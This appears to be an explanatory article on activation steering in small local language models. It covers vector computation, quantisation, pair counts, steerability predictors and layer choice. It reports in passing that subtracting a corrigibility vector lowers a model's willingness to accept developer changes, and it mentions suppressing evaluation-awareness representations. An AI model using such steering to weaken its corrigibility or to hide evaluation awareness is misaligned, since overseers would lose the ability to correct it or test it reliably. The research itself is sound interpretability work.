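# Activation steering in small language models run on local hardware

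## What activation steering is and why it needs a model you can open

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or changing the prompt. While the model generates text, a program adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's intermediate results, called activations. Depending on the vector, the output becomes more cheerful, less toxic, more focused on weddings or more likely to be a refusal. The program needs access to the activations while the model runs, which people have when they run a downloaded model on their own machine. Their models tend to be small, though, and are often compressed to fit in memory, so it is unclear how much of the published evidence applies to them.

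### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. For each token, every layer computes an update from that token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the token's vector. This running vector, one per token, is called the residual stream. It has the same number of entries at every layer. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the 12-layer version with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) has 768 entries per vector. GPT-2-XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters, has 1,600. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the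 layers again.

Since layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, a program can add to it too. Later layers then receive the sum, with nothing to mark which part the program added.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, point out that in most programs, adding values to loosely targeted places in memory would not give sensible results. They propose that steering changes the text in an orderly way because a network represents features of its input as directions in the space of activations, and the direction for, say, love versus hate stays about the same across many inputs. If so, pushing the stream along that direction pushes the text toward love. This is a hypothesis, and a good part of the evidence for it comes from steering experiments, so it does not guarantee that a new behaviour will have a usable direction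 in a new model.

### Computing the vector and adding it

To build a steering vector, one collects examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not, runs them all through the model, records the residual stream at one chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

This is the difference of means, which Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, describes as the most common form of steering. To use the vector, the program replaces the residual stream at that layer, token after token, with

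$$h + \alpha v$$

where the number α is the steering strength. A positive α makes the behaviour more likely, a negative α makes it less likely, and α = 0 leaves the model as it was. That last case makes a handy control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the experimenters added αv at layer 40, halfway up the network, and always took the most probable next token. With the randomness gone, any difference from the α = 0 run had to come from α.

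The examples usually come in contrast pairs that differ in little besides the behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Both members of a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the letter for the opposite answer. They averaged the differences over the whole set, hundreds of pairs in some cases, which is equivalent to subtracting one mean from the other. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", which gave a noisier vector.

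A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a model whose residual stream has only three entries, and suppose we want it to write kinder hotel reviews. At the chosen layer, two kind reviews give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), with mean (3, 1, 1). Two harsh ones give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), with mean (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is the difference:

$$v = (3,1,1) - (1,2,1) = (2,-1,0)$$

The third entry varies between reviews, perhaps with the size of the hotel, but the examples are matched so that it varies in the same way on both sides and cancels out.

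The model is now partway through a new review, with h = (1, 2, 5), and the next word will be either "lovely" or "dreadful". The score of "lovely" is the first entry of h, and the score of "dreadful" is the second. To turn these scores into probabilities, we exponentiate each one and divide by the sum of the exponentials.

| Strength α | h + αv | Probability of "lovely" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 3, 5) | 0.02 |
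| 0 | (1, 2, 5) | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | (2, 1.5, 5) | 0.62 |
| 1 | (3, 1, 5) | 0.88 |
| 2 | (5, 0, 5) | 0.99 |

At α = 10 the vector becomes (21, −8, 5). The third entry is still 5, but the added vector is now about four times as long as the original h. Transformer layers typically rescale the stream to a standard size before computing with it, and after rescaling to length 1 the third entry falls from 0.91 to 0.22. So a very strong push drowns out the other information in the stream. Real models have thousands of entries and many layers above the steered one, so the response is messier than in this table, but the same trade-off appears.

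In Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing each behaviour. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let developers change the model, it was 0.45 with the steering vector subtracted (α = −1), 0.57 unsteered and 0.83 with the vector added (α = +1). For sycophancy, the corresponding figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so subtracting the vector lowered the probability but adding it did not raise it. Larger multipliers made free-form text worse, so they restricted the range of α.

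Papers also differ in which token positions they steer. Panickssery and colleagues steered every position after the user's prompt, Makarov steered every position including the prompt, and Turner and colleagues steered only some positions, aligned with the start of the prompt. A strength of 2 can therefore be a rather different intervention from one paper to another.

### Why a commercial API does not allow it

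Building v requires reading the residual stream at some layer, and using v requires writing to the stream before the next layer runs. An ordinary commercial API allows neither. Its customers send text and get text back, sometimes with a few token probabilities, but the activations stay on the provider's computers.

Activation steering requires a model that stores and exposes its activations at the chosen layer. Turner and colleagues list this as a limit of their method because APIs generally do not allow it. The limit still applied to GPT-5.5, for which only OpenAI could find or expose steering vectors, according to Goedecke's blog post *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*. It depends on what providers choose to offer, since a company could accept a vector along with a prompt. Downloadable weights likewise do not help a person who uses the model through someone else's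 text-only server.

A local copy of the model removes the obstacle. The weights are a file on disk and a program runs the layers one after another, so whoever controls the program can insert a function between two layers. Panickssery and colleagues did this with standard tools, the Transformers library and PyTorch. Some programs for home use have steering built in, including DwarfStar 4, which Goedecke mentions.

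Steering adds little computation. Steering one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 takes 4,096 additions per token, while running the model itself takes several billion multiplications. Building the vector also takes few resources because it requires only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model from input to output. Training also needs backward passes, which calculate how to adjust the weights and take much more memory. Turner and colleagues conclude that any machine able to run a model can steer it.

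### What fits on a local machine

That makes memory the main constraint. The number of bytes a model needs is its parameter count times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits, the usual format for running a model uncompressed, a billion parameters take 2 GB. At 8 bits they take 1 GB, and at 4 bits they take 0.5 GB.

The three size ranges that matter for local use are under 2 billion parameters, 2 to 4 billion, and 7 to 9 billion. The table applies the arithmetic to models from two steering studies, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) and *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026).

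| Band | Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.6 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Under 2 billion | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 3.4 GB | 1.7 GB | 0.9 GB |
| 2 to 4 billion | Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 6.0 GB | 3.0 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 2 to 4 billion | Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 8.0 GB | 4.0 GB | 2.0 GB |
| 7 to 9 billion | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 7.2 billion | 14.4 GB | 7.2 GB | 3.6 GB |
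| 7 to 9 billion | Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 billion | 18.4 GB | 9.2 GB | 4.6 GB |

These figures are lower bounds. They cover only the weights, and running a model also takes memory for its record of earlier tokens, which grows with the conversation. Compressed formats also store some scaling constants and often leave a few parts of the model at 16 bits. People compress models to fit them into limited memory. Of the precisions listed here, Gemma-2-9B fits on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory only at 4 bits.

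The compression here is weight-only quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits and keeps the activations at 16. INT8 gives each weight one of 256 levels, and the common implementation separately handles the few dimensions with unusually large values, where rounding would do the most harm. NF4 has only 16 levels, spaced to suit the roughly bell-shaped distribution of trained weights. Because the residual stream stays at 16 bits, the addition h + αv is the same operation as in the uncompressed model. But h changes, because slightly wrong weights produce slightly different activations, and v also changes if you compute it on the compressed model.

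### The sizes researchers actually used

Many people first encountered steering through *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration that Anthropic ran for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic had found a pattern of activity inside its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplified it. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the steered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Although this demonstration used a large commercial model, it gives no reason to doubt that steering works on small local ones.

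Steering has worked in models with far fewer than 2 billion parameters. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. For each target sentence, they used gradient descent to search for a vector that made the model produce that sentence, and they recovered sentences almost perfectly. Then, in a method very close to the one people use now, they averaged such vectors separately over 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant and shop reviews, subtracted one mean from the other, and used the result to flip the sentiment of new sentences.

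Activation addition followed in 2023. In the first version of their paper, *Activation Addition*, Turner and colleagues demonstrated the method on GPT-2 and repeated it on GPT-J-6B and Llama-13B. The later version uses GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) for the topic experiments, and OPT at 6.7 billion and LLaMA-3-8B for toxicity and sentiment. GPT-2-XL, the smallest of these three, gave the clearest result. With a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of its completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without it. Toxicity fell modestly on the larger models. An automatic toxicity score dropped from 0.134 to 0.112 on OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 on LLaMA-3-8B, and OPT's text became noticeably less fluent.

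Most later work builds on contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues. They tested it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, not on the full 7-to-70-billion range that their introduction gives for the Llama 2 family. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) added the 70-billion model. Wu and colleagues have since studied 17 open models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and found a significant effect at every size where they tested steering, though whether the effect grows or shrinks with size is disputed.

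There are fewer demonstrations on commercial models, and the ones cited here come from the company that owns the weights. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published after the bridge demonstration, is a case study on social bias in the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on suppressing the model's internal representations of being under evaluation. These demonstrations add little to a comparison by model size because Anthropic does not publish parameter counts. Anthropic also found the direction for the bridge demonstration differently, by training a second network to pick recurring patterns out of the activations. This takes far more computation than subtracting two averages.

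Activation steering was developed on models close in size to the 7-to-9-billion-parameter range, so someone steering an 8-billion-parameter model at home at 16 bits is working near the conditions of the original experiments. Many experiments have also steered models below 2 billion parameters, but mostly towards topics, sentiment and single concepts. Wu and colleagues, for instance, checked whether a "Paris" direction made words about Paris more probable than words about Tokyo. A harder test is whether a model that small can keep up a steered manner or disposition through a long answer.

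Compression is a separate concern. Bhandari and Wade note that steering research typically assumes uncompressed models, but the home user runs a 4-bit file and may want to reuse a vector that someone else computed at 16 bits. Wu and colleagues did run their models of 24 billion parameters and above at 4 or 8 bits, but we can infer little about a compressed 3-billion-parameter model from a compressed 70-billion-parameter one.

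People also copy settings from one model to another, and these don't always transfer. Layer 13 worked best in Llama 2 7B, but the smallest GPT-2 has no layer 13. Strength settings don't transfer reliably either. In the toy case, α = 1 moved h by 41% of its length. Across the Qwen3 models, Wu and colleagues found that adding the raw difference of means once amounts to between 12% and 27% of the residual stream's length, with no clear dependence on model size. Anyone applying a recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter one needs to know which parts to work out again.

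## Computing a steering vector and predicting whether it will work

A steering vector is specific to one model. Models differ in the width of the residual stream and in which directions represent which features, so switching from an 8-billion- to a 3-billion-parameter model means computing the vector again, which doesn't take long. Whether a vector works depends heavily on the behaviour, but the activations recorded while computing it give a fair indication in advance.

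### From contrast pairs to a vector

Much of the research on this question takes its contrast pairs from the Model-Written Evaluations, a public collection of question sets written by a language model. Each set has about 1,000 questions that test for one behaviour. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), gives an example for short-sightedness, a question that offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The text that shows the behaviour is the question followed by "Answer: (B", and the other text in the pair ends with "Answer: (A" instead.

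If the short-sighted answer were always B, the average would also contain the difference between the letters. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore randomised which letter labelled the answer that showed the behaviour.

The next choice is the token position. In pairs like these, the program records the residual stream at the answer letter. No earlier position would work, because the stream at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the two streams are identical until the letter.

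In a different format, which leaves off the letter, both texts contain the same question but begin with opposite instructions, and the program records the activations at the last token before the answer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper from the same project as the thesis, compares seven formats that combine answer letters, instructions and five worked examples. Vectors built from the same questions often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths, so 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle) ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. No format steered clearly better than the others, but all the test questions were plain multiple-choice ones, which may have favoured the vectors built from answer letters.

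The program records the model's activations on each text in one forward pass, then takes the difference of means. Changing which texts are paired with each other would not change the vector, but it would invalidate one of the diagnostics below.

The raw difference usually needs no normalising, because α = 1 already moves the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it. Tan and colleagues chose the difference of means partly for this reason. Alternatives such as principal component analysis return a vector of length 1, so the user has to find a suitable scale. Tan and colleagues did rescale vectors when comparing ones extracted under different prompts for the same behaviour, because otherwise a longer vector could look like a better one.

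Computing a difference of means for 250 pairs takes 500 forward passes and, unlike training a vector by gradient descent, no backward passes. If each text has 100 tokens, a machine that processes 500 tokens per second gets through all 50,000 in under two minutes. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, saving one activation vector per text at 16 bits takes about 4 MB for one layer and about 130 MB for all 32 layers.

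### How many pairs are enough

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, built vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B, increasing the number of pairs along the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). They report diminishing returns at around 80 samples in the summary and around 100 in the body. A fivefold increase from 160 pairs to the full training set made almost no difference.

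When Hao and colleagues steered at strength 2, vectors from very few pairs also lowered scores more on MMLU, a general knowledge test. On the 8B model, a one-pair vector lowered the score by 30.7% and a three-pair vector by 4.8%, while vectors from five or more pairs raised it slightly. On the 70B model, the drop shrank from 60% with one pair to between 7% and 14% with five or more.

Braun measured how stable the steering vector is for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs at layer 13, then compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets at each size. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which slightly inflates the similarity for the larger subsets. Braun chose 250 pairs for the main experiments.

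A short calculation shows why the numbers come out in this range. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations of pair i, let v be the average over a very large number of pairs, and let r be the typical length of dᵢ divided by the length of v. The part of dᵢ that isn't v has a squared length of about (r² − 1)‖v‖². Averaging n independent pairs divides this by n, so the vector from n pairs has a cosine similarity with v of roughly

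$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (r^2-1)/n}}$$

Braun found that r was about 2 for the behaviours that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst. Putting those values into the formula gives:

| Pairs | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

So 80 pairs are plenty for a behaviour on which the pairs agree, but a difficult behaviour needs more. In Braun's curves, too, the more steerable behaviours settle with fewer pairs.

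However, more pairs only bring the vector closer to its long-run average, which may be a poor direction to steer in. With the formats that used instructions and no answer letter, ten pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95 on most behaviours, but those vectors steered no better than the rest.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested 40 question sets, most of them from the Model-Written Evaluations, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question x they took the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) of the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁺, and the answer that doesn't, y⁻:

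$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged m over the test questions at each strength, and fitted a straight line to the averages. They use the slope of that line to measure steerability. A slope of 2 means raising α by 1 moves the balance between the two answers by 2 logits, which would raise an answer's probability from 50% to 88%.

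Tan and colleagues also computed the slope for each question separately and found a wide spread for every behaviour. For several behaviours, steering moved the model's answers away from the behaviour on almost half the questions. Some question sets, including the one on short-sightedness, split into two clusters, so hardly any individual question had a slope near the average.

Braun and colleagues found the same on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. At α = 1, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. None of the seven prompt formats used during extraction fixed this, as the share was between 29% and 43% for all of them. A user who checks only the average effect could easily miss these failures.

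Part of the variation comes from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues found that a vector might steer well when B showed the behaviour and badly when A did, or the reverse, depending on the question set. The same happened with "Yes" and "No". They had balanced the letters in the extraction data, so the difference didn't come from one letter being more common there. These superficial properties explained much of the variance between questions in some sets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

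A vector may work less well on text unlike its contrast pairs. Tan and colleagues added instructions to the test prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steerability with and without these instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but was somewhat lower on average with them. Hao and colleagues replaced the questions themselves with 540 that resembled real user requests, half of them open-ended, and had a 70-billion-parameter model grade the steered answers for behaviour and coherence. Vectors from the Model-Written Evaluations made no obvious difference on either Llama 3 model.

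These results are compatible, because Tan and colleagues still used multiple-choice questions from the original sets as test prompts. The test by Hao and colleagues is closer to steering a chat. Contrast pairs that resemble the conversations in which the vector will be used may therefore work better, although Hao and colleagues did not test this.

### Predicting steerability from the activations

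Since the recorded pairs already contain information about how consistently the model represents a behaviour, it makes sense to look there for an explanation. Braun and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector:

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v \cdot d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

This is the agreement between pairs. When the differences have similar lengths, as they did here, it is close to 1/r, so the r values of 2 and 4 above correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and 0.25. Low agreement means that a single fixed vector poorly approximates the change needed for each pair. Answer letters can also lower the agreement. If the letter's contribution to dᵢ changes sign from pair to pair, randomising the letters removes it from the average but leaves it in the individual differences.

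Their other measure was separation along the steering vector. They projected every activation onto v, which gives one number per text, and computed

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean projections with and without the behaviour, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Across the 36 behaviours, agreement and d′ both had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. All of this was in one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, at one layer.

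Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models from three families. They used 38 question sets (26 on personality and attitudes, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety), computed the vector on half of each set and measured steerability on the other half. Alongside agreement, they tested a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

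The traces in the denominator add up the variances of all entries of the stream, separately for texts with and without the behaviour. The hotel reviews from the toy case show how this differs from agreement. Their two pair differences are (1, 0, 0) and (3, −2, 0), whose average cosine similarity with v = (2, −1, 0) is 0.94. The squared length of v is 5 and the variances add up to 4, so the SNR is 1.25. The third entry cancels within each pair and does nothing to agreement, but it varies between reviews and accounts for half of the noise in the SNR. (The reviews' d′ is 3.2, also unaffected by the third entry.)

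The last two measures are more complex. Manifold capacity is 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can, with high probability, separate random projections of the two groups. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the pair differences occupy, using the distances from each difference to its two nearest neighbours.

The table gives the correlation of each measure with steerability over all combinations of question set and layer. The first number is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the second is the rank (Spearman) correlation.

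| Model | SNR | Agreement | Manifold capacity | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.16 / 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.30 / 0.12 |
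| Qwen3 14B | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.21 / −0.08 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor. It has the highest ordinary correlation in five of the six models, but agreement has a slightly higher rank correlation in all six. Either is adequate in practice, and both work at least as well on the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models as on the larger ones.

These figures mix differences between behaviours with differences between layers. For a user who has fixed a layer and wants to compare behaviours, the correlations with layer effects removed are more relevant. For SNR, these range from 0.64 to 0.79 across the six models. The value for Llama 3.2 3B is 0.70, or about half the variance in steerability. Within the personality sets, SNR correlates with steerability at 0.65 on Llama 3.2 3B and 0.58 on Qwen3 4B. These correlations are high enough to rank candidate behaviours,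 but there may be many exceptions.

Some of the correlation may also come from the length of v. When pair differences disagree they cancel, which makes v shorter. Both research groups multiplied the raw vector by α, so behaviours with low agreement got a smaller push at the same α. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the squared length of v as a predictor on its own, using the personality sets. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.60 and 0.72 on the Qwen and Gemma models, higher than SNR's on Qwen3 4B, but only 0.12 and −0.03 on the two Llamas. Length therefore helps explain the correlation in some models. It can't easily explain why agreement also predicts the share of questions that move the wrong way, since that share depends only on the direction of each change.

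Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the measures detect by generating artificial activations with a known behaviour direction among 20 to 120 other active features. Across 6,000 runs, how closely the difference of means matched the true direction had a rank correlation of 0.91 with SNR and 0.90 with agreement. This supports the view that steering works when the averaging has recovered the right direction. But the simulation assumes that a right direction exists, so it does not cover behaviours that have none.

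Training a classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart is a poor way to predict whether steering will work. Braun tried two standard linear methods, and both separated the groups with little or no overlap even for behaviours that steered badly. There were 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each, and a flat boundary can almost always separate that many points in that many dimensions, whatever their labels, so a perfect score on the classifier's own training data means very little.

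### Is it the behaviour or the model?

Tan and colleagues argue that steerability is mostly a property of the question set. Across the 40 sets, steerability in Llama 2 7B had a rank correlation of 0.77 with steerability in Qwen 1.5 14B, although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. An appendix adds Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, and the correlations between all pairs of models are again high. Tan and colleagues also repeated the search over layers for the worst question sets, in case another layer worked better for those behaviours, but almost all had the same best layer as before.

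A question set tests a behaviour through one particular way of asking about it, so a bad result doesn't prove that the behaviour can't be steered. Tan and colleagues suggest that the questions may be too few or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that what people call one behaviour may be several inside the model. A user can address the first problem by writing better pairs, and the last by choosing a narrower behaviour.

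Other failures depend more on the model. How much a vector's effect varied from question to question correlated at only 0.47 between Llama and Qwen, so a vector with a similar average effect in two models can be less consistent in one of them. Changing the prompts reduced steerability more in Qwen than in Llama, and the two models' rankings of question sets agreed less well under the changed prompts (0.59). Steerability also carried over less well to prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved differently, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it rarely does.

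There is little evidence about very small models. Gemma 2 2B is the only model under 3 billion parameters on which any of these studies measured the steerability of difference-of-means vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their smaller group as 1 to 4 billion parameters, but the smallest model in their results is Llama 3.2 3B. The finding that behaviours keep roughly the same order of difficulty therefore extends down to Gemma 2 2B, but the studies tested agreement and SNR only on models with at least 3 billion parameters.

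### A check before steering

Agreement is the easiest of these measures to compute at home, but each pair's difference is part of the average it is compared with, which inflates the result. Even if the differences had nothing in common, their similarity to the average of n pairs would be about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten pairs. Computing the vector on half the pairs and measuring agreement on the other half avoids this.

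1. Write about 100 contrast pairs in the style of the intended conversations. If they end in answer letters, balance the letters.
2. Write or download as many pairs, in the same format, for a behaviour that is known to steer well. Willingness to accept a neutral change of goals, the set called corrigible-neutral-HHH, was among the more steerable ones in the tests by Tan and colleagues.
3. Record the last token of every text at a layer near the middle of the model, and put the pairs in random order.
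4. Run the following lines for each behaviour, where `pos` and `neg` hold one activation per row.

```python
import numpy as np

d = pos.astype("float32") - neg.astype("float32")
half = len(d) // 2
v, rest = d[:half].mean(axis=0), d[half:]
lengths = np.linalg.norm(rest, axis=1) * np.linalg.norm(v)
agreement = (rest @ v / lengths).mean()
```

Going by the r values above, the best behaviours in Braun's paper would score about 0.49 with 50 pairs in each half, and the worst about 0.22 or lower. Those numbers come from answer-letter pairs in Llama 2 7B and aren't thresholds for other models or formats, so the test includes a comparison behaviour. If the new behaviour scores far below the comparison behaviour, the pairs probably need rewriting or the behaviour needs narrowing. If both score close to zero, the problem is more likely to be the layer, the token position or a bug in the recording code.

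## Choosing the layer in a model with fewer layers

The check above records activations near the middle of the model, where most people also steer. The middle is a reasonable starting point for a manner or a disposition, but in two small models a vector for a single fact had no effect there. A layer number copied from another model is even less reliable, because small models differ widely in how many layers they have.

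### How small models differ in build

A model's size depends mostly on its number of layers and the width of its residual stream, so reducing either makes it smaller. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, while MobileLLM-125M has 30 with a tenth of the parameters. Liu, Zhao and colleagues chose this design in *MobileLLM* (2024) after training 19 models of about 125 or 350 million parameters with different depths and widths. The deeper, narrower models generally scored better on common-sense and reading tests. At 125 million parameters, models with 30 or even 42 layers did much better than those with 12, the number in most earlier models of that size. One MobileLLM variant runs every layer twice in a row with the same weights, so a program that attaches a steering vector to a layer would add it twice per token.

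Other designs change what happens inside a layer. In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them to process each token. *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes phone models of this kind with 1.3 to 5.3 billion parameters, of which only 0.3 to 0.9 billion are active for any one token. The experts still add their output to an ordinary residual stream.

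Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes hybrid models that replace most attention layers with short convolutions. An attention layer can use information from any earlier token, but these convolutions combine each token with only the two before it. LFM2-1.2B keeps attention in 6 of its 16 layers, and LFM2-2.6B in 8 of 30. A program can add a vector to the residual stream as usual, but the effect of a vector added after the last attention layer can spread only to nearby tokens. The choice of layer may therefore depend on where the attention layers are as well as on depth.

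Layer 13, the best one in Llama 2 7B, therefore sits in quite different places:

| Model | Layers | Width | Relative depth of layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.81 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.81 |
| LFM2-1.2B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | 0.50 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 30 | 2,048 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.41 |

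Models of the same size can also have different numbers of layers. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) steers "middle-to-late" layers, which are layers 17 to 19 in Qwen3-4B and 46 to 48 in MiniCPM3-4B. The MiniCPM3-4B layer numbers can't be reused in Qwen3-4B, which has only 36 layers.

Relative depth is a better unit, and it transfers well between models in some families. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* reports that steering refusal works best at a relative depth of about 0.4. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a search over all layers for seven behaviours. The best layers were at 0.35 to 0.52 in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but at 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5. Steering at 0.4 in Qwen2.5 would therefore be at least six layers too early.

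### The Linear Accessibility Profile

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a way to find the layer without steering the model. To choose the next token, a transformer rescales its final residual-stream vector and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. The stream has the same width throughout, so the same step works on the vector from an earlier layer. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the token the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers.

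Billa applies it to prompts with one correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of", and counts how often that token comes first:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v\left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\right)_v=t_i\right]$$

Here h is the residual stream after layer ℓ at the end of prompt i, Norm is the model's final rescaling, W_U is the output matrix and t is the correct token. The bracket equals 1 if its two sides match and 0 otherwise. The rule is to steer at the layer where A_lin is highest.

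The full profile has two more numbers for each layer. The first is the accuracy of a small network that Billa trains to recover the correct token from the same activations. If the network succeeds where the logit lens fails, the information is present in a form that the output matrix can't decode. In Gemma-2-2B, the network could continue sequences such as the days of the week with 91% accuracy at layer 5, while A_lin stayed at zero until layer 18. The second number measures how much the later layers amplify a tiny random change to the activations, because steering has unpredictable effects where they amplify it a lot.

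The argument for A_lin is that adding a vector to the stream roughly adds that vector's own scores to the output. In the toy hotel model, the output depends only on the first two entries, so by this approximation v = (2, −1, 0) raises the score of "lovely" relative to "dreadful", and (0, 0, 2) changes neither score. The approximation ignores the layers in between, which could turn a change in the third entry into a change in the first two. It is therefore most accurate near the end of the network, where fewer layers remain.

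#### Which concepts respond

Billa first compared five tasks, from arithmetic to analogies, that differed in prompt format and number of possible answers. This comparison found no significant correlation between A_lin and the effect of steering (0.18). Billa then wrote 25 controlled concept families, each with two one-token answers, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and hot or cold. Every family had consistent templates and about 88 prompts per answer. The comparison uses 24 families on Gemma-2-2B and 23 on the other four models because some answers turned out not to be single tokens.

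For each family, Billa took the highest A_lin at any layer and the largest rise in the target word's probability under steering. The rank correlation between these two measures was 0.86 on each of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, 0.90 on Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.91 on Llama-3.1-8B. It was only 0.42 on the smallest Pythia model, which has 160 million parameters.

Part of this correlation is a floor effect, as Billa acknowledges. Many families had an A_lin near zero and didn't respond to steering, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Among families with a peak above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three models. These figures are rough, since there were only about ten families per model. For models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, A_lin seems better for ruling out concepts that won't respond to steering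 than for ranking the rest.

One exception is telling even from odd numbers, which reached 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, but steering had little effect on it because the vector did not point toward the word "odd". Billa names gender as a second exception, with a rise of 0.012, but the table of families lists 0.151, one of the larger effects.

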